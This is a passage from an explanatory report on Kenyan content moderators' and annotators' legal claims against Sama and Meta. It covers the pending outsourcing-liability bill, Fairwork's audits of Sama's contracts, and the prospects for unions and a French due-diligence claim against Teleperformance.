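A worker could sue only the outsourcing firm for unpaid overtime, notice or severance. This avoids the question of whether Meta can be sued, which took from May 2022 to September 2024 to settle, and the claim relies on rules that set fixed amounts. The case would not change the terms for anyone else, and the worker may recover less than a lawyer costs.

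Sama's liquidation makes suing it much less attractive for its former staff, because they cannot collect a judgment from a company with no assets. Meta can still pay, so the moderators' effort to keep it in the case has mattered more since November. Teleperformance's staff do not have this problem. Because a case can take a long time, it is important for any worker to request records early, before the firm deletes them.

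### The bill on outsourcing

The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill (Senate Bill No. 51 of 2024), now in Parliament, could block claims against clients such as Meta. The bill, sponsored by Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, appeared in the official gazette on 11 November 2024, less than eight weeks after the appeal ruling.

Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), a page on a site that tracks Kenya's Parliament, reproduces the text. For outsourcing, the bill would change the Employment Act in these ways:

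- An "employee" would include someone who works remotely or on site "within a business process outsourcing arrangement".
- An "employer" would be a person who has entered into a contract of service to employ someone, whether remotely or on site.
- An outsourcing firm would have to give staff the tools, equipment and resources they need, even if a client owns them.
- The firm would be "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the contract, and could not defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the work.

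The bill's text would increase outsourcing firms' liability, and TechCabal interprets it that way in *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. One lawyer told TechCabal that the added risk and cost could put outsourcing companies off Kenya. President William Ruto described the bill differently, telling outsourcing companies at a town hall in late 2024 that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Fairwork also describes the bill as one that could limit outsourcing firms' liability.

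The bill would probably protect the clients, but less explicitly than TIME concluded, since no clause forbids a worker to sue a client. Meta could argue that it signed no contract of service with any moderator and that the law now assigns every claim to the outsourcing firm. The workers could answer that the bill does not make the firm *solely* responsible, and that a court has already considered who controlled the work, not just who signed the contract.

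If Meta's reading prevailed, workers would depend entirely on the outsourcing firm staying solvent to pay their claims. If Sama, the undisputed employer, ran out of money before a worker's claim was resolved, the worker would have no claim against the client whose departure ended the job.

The bill could help some workers, though the gains are modest compared with losing the right to sue Meta. Mutemi's comment to TIME that the bill offers workers no protection goes a little too far. The duty to supply tools could help annotators who work from home for an outsourcing firm, some of whom may now pay for their own equipment or internet connection. The new definition of an employee might also help remote workers whom a firm calls contractors, though they would still have to show that they had a contract of service.

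#### The argument about jobs

The government argues that the bill will create jobs. Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services, and Fairwork cites World Bank estimates of 11.9% youth unemployment in Kenya. Cheruiyot said that companies in the industry had asked for the change, but did not name them. He also said the change would help unemployed young people without weakening workplace protections. Meta told TIME that it had not lobbied for the bill.

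Ruto said that Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its trouble in Kenya. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), a September investigation, likewise reports that Sama took its dispute with the moderators to the President. It lists this among at least 12 publicly documented engagements between Kenya and technology companies since 2023, and finds that the negotiations behind many of them remain hidden. Ruto's remarks make the contact easy to believe, but they do not establish that Sama wrote or requested any particular clause. A company seeking protection from lawsuits would have had little reason to ask for the clause that makes it liable.

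There is some evidence that lawsuits can lead to job losses, as Sama cited them when it went into liquidation. But the bill would not have protected Sama, because Sama was the direct employer and would have remained responsible for every claim. The bill could have helped only indirectly, if clients became more willing to buy from Kenya once they no longer risked being sued there.

The sector's larger weakness may be its dependence on a few foreign buyers. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs after Meta ends contract* notes that weeks before the cuts, the government had announced a $10 million investment pledge by ADEC Innovations, tied to 2,000 outsourcing jobs. Sama's 1,108 redundancies equalled more than half of that number. Stronger protection for clients would not make it harder for them to leave.

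Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has in effect put it on Meta's side. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, has called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

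#### The bill's progress and the challenge to it

The bill reached its third reading in the Senate, normally a house's final stage, on 7 August 2025. Mzalendo records no presidential assent, so the bill is not law. Kipruto reported in 2026 that a bill before the National Assembly would shield foreign technology firms. This is probably the same bill, which would also need that house's approval.

Thirty-five workers affiliated with the Africa Tech Workers Movement have gone to court to stop *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Parliament of Kenya, 2024), according to Fairwork, which does not report a result. They will have to answer the objection that Parliament could still amend or drop the bill. They will also be contradicting its official memorandum, which states that the bill limits no fundamental rights or freedoms.

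Mutemi expects the existing cases to survive even if the bill passes, because they rely on constitutional rights as well as employment law. A future annotator claiming only unpaid overtime would not have that protection and could probably sue only the outsourcing firm.

### What Fairwork obtained from Sama

Fairwork has changed contract wording faster than any court has. It has no legal power over the companies it scores, so it relies on publicity and their wish for a better score. This led Sama to make 24 changes or commitments in 2023 and 22 more in 2025.

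Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes listed in 2023, so at most 17 had taken effect by the second assessment. Four of the 22 changes listed in 2025 had been promised but not yet made. Another of the 22, the option of time off in lieu, had been on the 2023 list and was introduced two years late.

Four of the 2025 changes altered the text of a contract, and one of these removed the wording on unpaid extra hours. Sama also rewrote the form workers use to consent to the collection of their personal data. The old form allowed wide sharing of the data with third parties and suggested that refusing consent might affect a worker's job. Sama stopped using screen-monitoring software in 2023.

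Sama agreed much less readily to changes that would have cost it money every month. It did not offer permanent contracts, make one-year contracts the default, pay severance at the end of a fixed term or include dependants' food in its living-wage calculation. It raised its lowest salary by KSh 685 a month. If all of its roughly 3,000 Kenyan workers had been on that salary, the raise would have cost about KSh 2.1 million ($16,000) a month.

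Assessors could not tell whether Sama could have afforded more, because the prices its clients pay are secret. They also depend on Sama for access, which it restricted in the second round.

A worker can enforce a change once it is in a signed contract. Management can withdraw a policy more easily, and a promise to an assessor gives the worker very little basis for a court claim. Any improvements Sama had made by October 2025 were fragile, because the company was in liquidation 13 months later and nothing obliges its annotators' next employer to copy its contract templates.

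### What clients require

Clients could secure the same changes at several suppliers at once by writing them into their outsourcing contracts. Meta says it already requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions", which it has told reporters include counselling and pay above the local industry standard.

Outsiders cannot read these agreements. The pay rule also requires little if the local industry pays badly. A firm could pay more than the Nairobi average and still pay an eighth of what moderators elsewhere earn, so Meta's statement and the moderators' complaint can both be accurate.

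Workers usually cannot enforce an agreement between two companies, so enforcement is left to the client, whose strongest sanction is to end the contract. Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, saying Sama had not met its standards, and 1,108 people lost their jobs. Meta has not said which standards Sama missed or whether they concerned workers. A client that wanted to protect workers could require back pay, set a deadline for correcting a clause, or pay for notice and severance when it withdraws.

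Fairwork has started a certification scheme that asks lead firms to put its standards into their supplier agreements and purchasing policies. Its assessors map the supply chain, review contracts and interview workers, then agree a plan for improvements with the lead firm. The firm earns the first certificate, "Onboard", during this initial examination. It earns the second, "Endorsed", only after a follow-up audit one to two years later confirms improvements. "Onboard" is therefore little evidence that workers' contracts have improved.

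Unlike the assessments of Sama, the scheme can cover the client company that sets the price. It is still voluntary, so the clients with the worst suppliers have the least reason to join.

### Unions and associations

A union can win terms that neither the employer nor the client is free to withdraw. Under Kenya's Labour Relations Act, a collective agreement becomes enforceable once registered with the employment court, and its terms become part of the contract of every employee it covers. A union could use such an agreement to cap extra hours, set a minimum contract length or fix a date for announcing renewals.

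No outsourcing firm in this sector is known to have signed a collective bargaining agreement for moderators or annotators. Sama came closest by adopting a freedom of association policy, which commits it to respect the right to join a union and bargain collectively, and explaining the policy to new staff. But by October 2025 it had recognised no independent workers' body and taken no steps towards an agreement, and Fairwork gave it no points for representation.

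Workers told Fairwork that they were afraid to organise. One described asking for higher pay or shorter hours and being told, "You have a choice; you can quit." Michael, a Sama worker, said that many colleagues would welcome a union but that management discouraged independent meetings. Sama held open meetings, or *barazas*, which managers led and moderated. Some staff thought them symbolic, and DHM says he and his colleagues learned at a baraza that they were about to lose their jobs.

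Short contracts also make it harder for a union to win recognition. The Labour Relations Act requires an employer to recognise a union only when the union represents a simple majority of the employees eligible to join. At Sama in 2025, that would have meant more than 1,500 members if nearly everyone was eligible. Organisers would have had to sign them up while contracts kept expiring, and people on the bench may not count as employees. Migrant moderators who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in Kenya, so they risk more than their wages.

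The African Content Moderators Union formed in 2023 and grew out of conditions at Sama, according to Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing*. Sama had left moderation by then, so the union could not bargain with the firm that had employed many of its members. The union has been more effective at producing evidence, through the questionnaire and the recovered contracts.

The Data Labelers Association has had some success without formal recognition. WageIndicator attributed the longer contracts at CloudFactory to the association's campaigning. The association has also proposed a code of conduct, which would bind only the companies that adopt it. Workers could rely on it in court only if those companies wrote its terms into their employment contracts. Clients could still use the code, which was drawn up by people who have done the work, as a list of conditions to demand from suppliers.

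Unions have also turned to French law on behalf of Teleperformance's workers. The law obliges large companies to prevent serious abuses in their subsidiaries and among their suppliers. The formal notice that CGT-FAPT announced in September 2026 gives the company three months to comply. After that, the unions and Kenyan groups behind the notice can ask a French court to order changes. Unlike the claims against Sama, this one targets a parent company that is still in business and still runs a moderation office in Nairobi.
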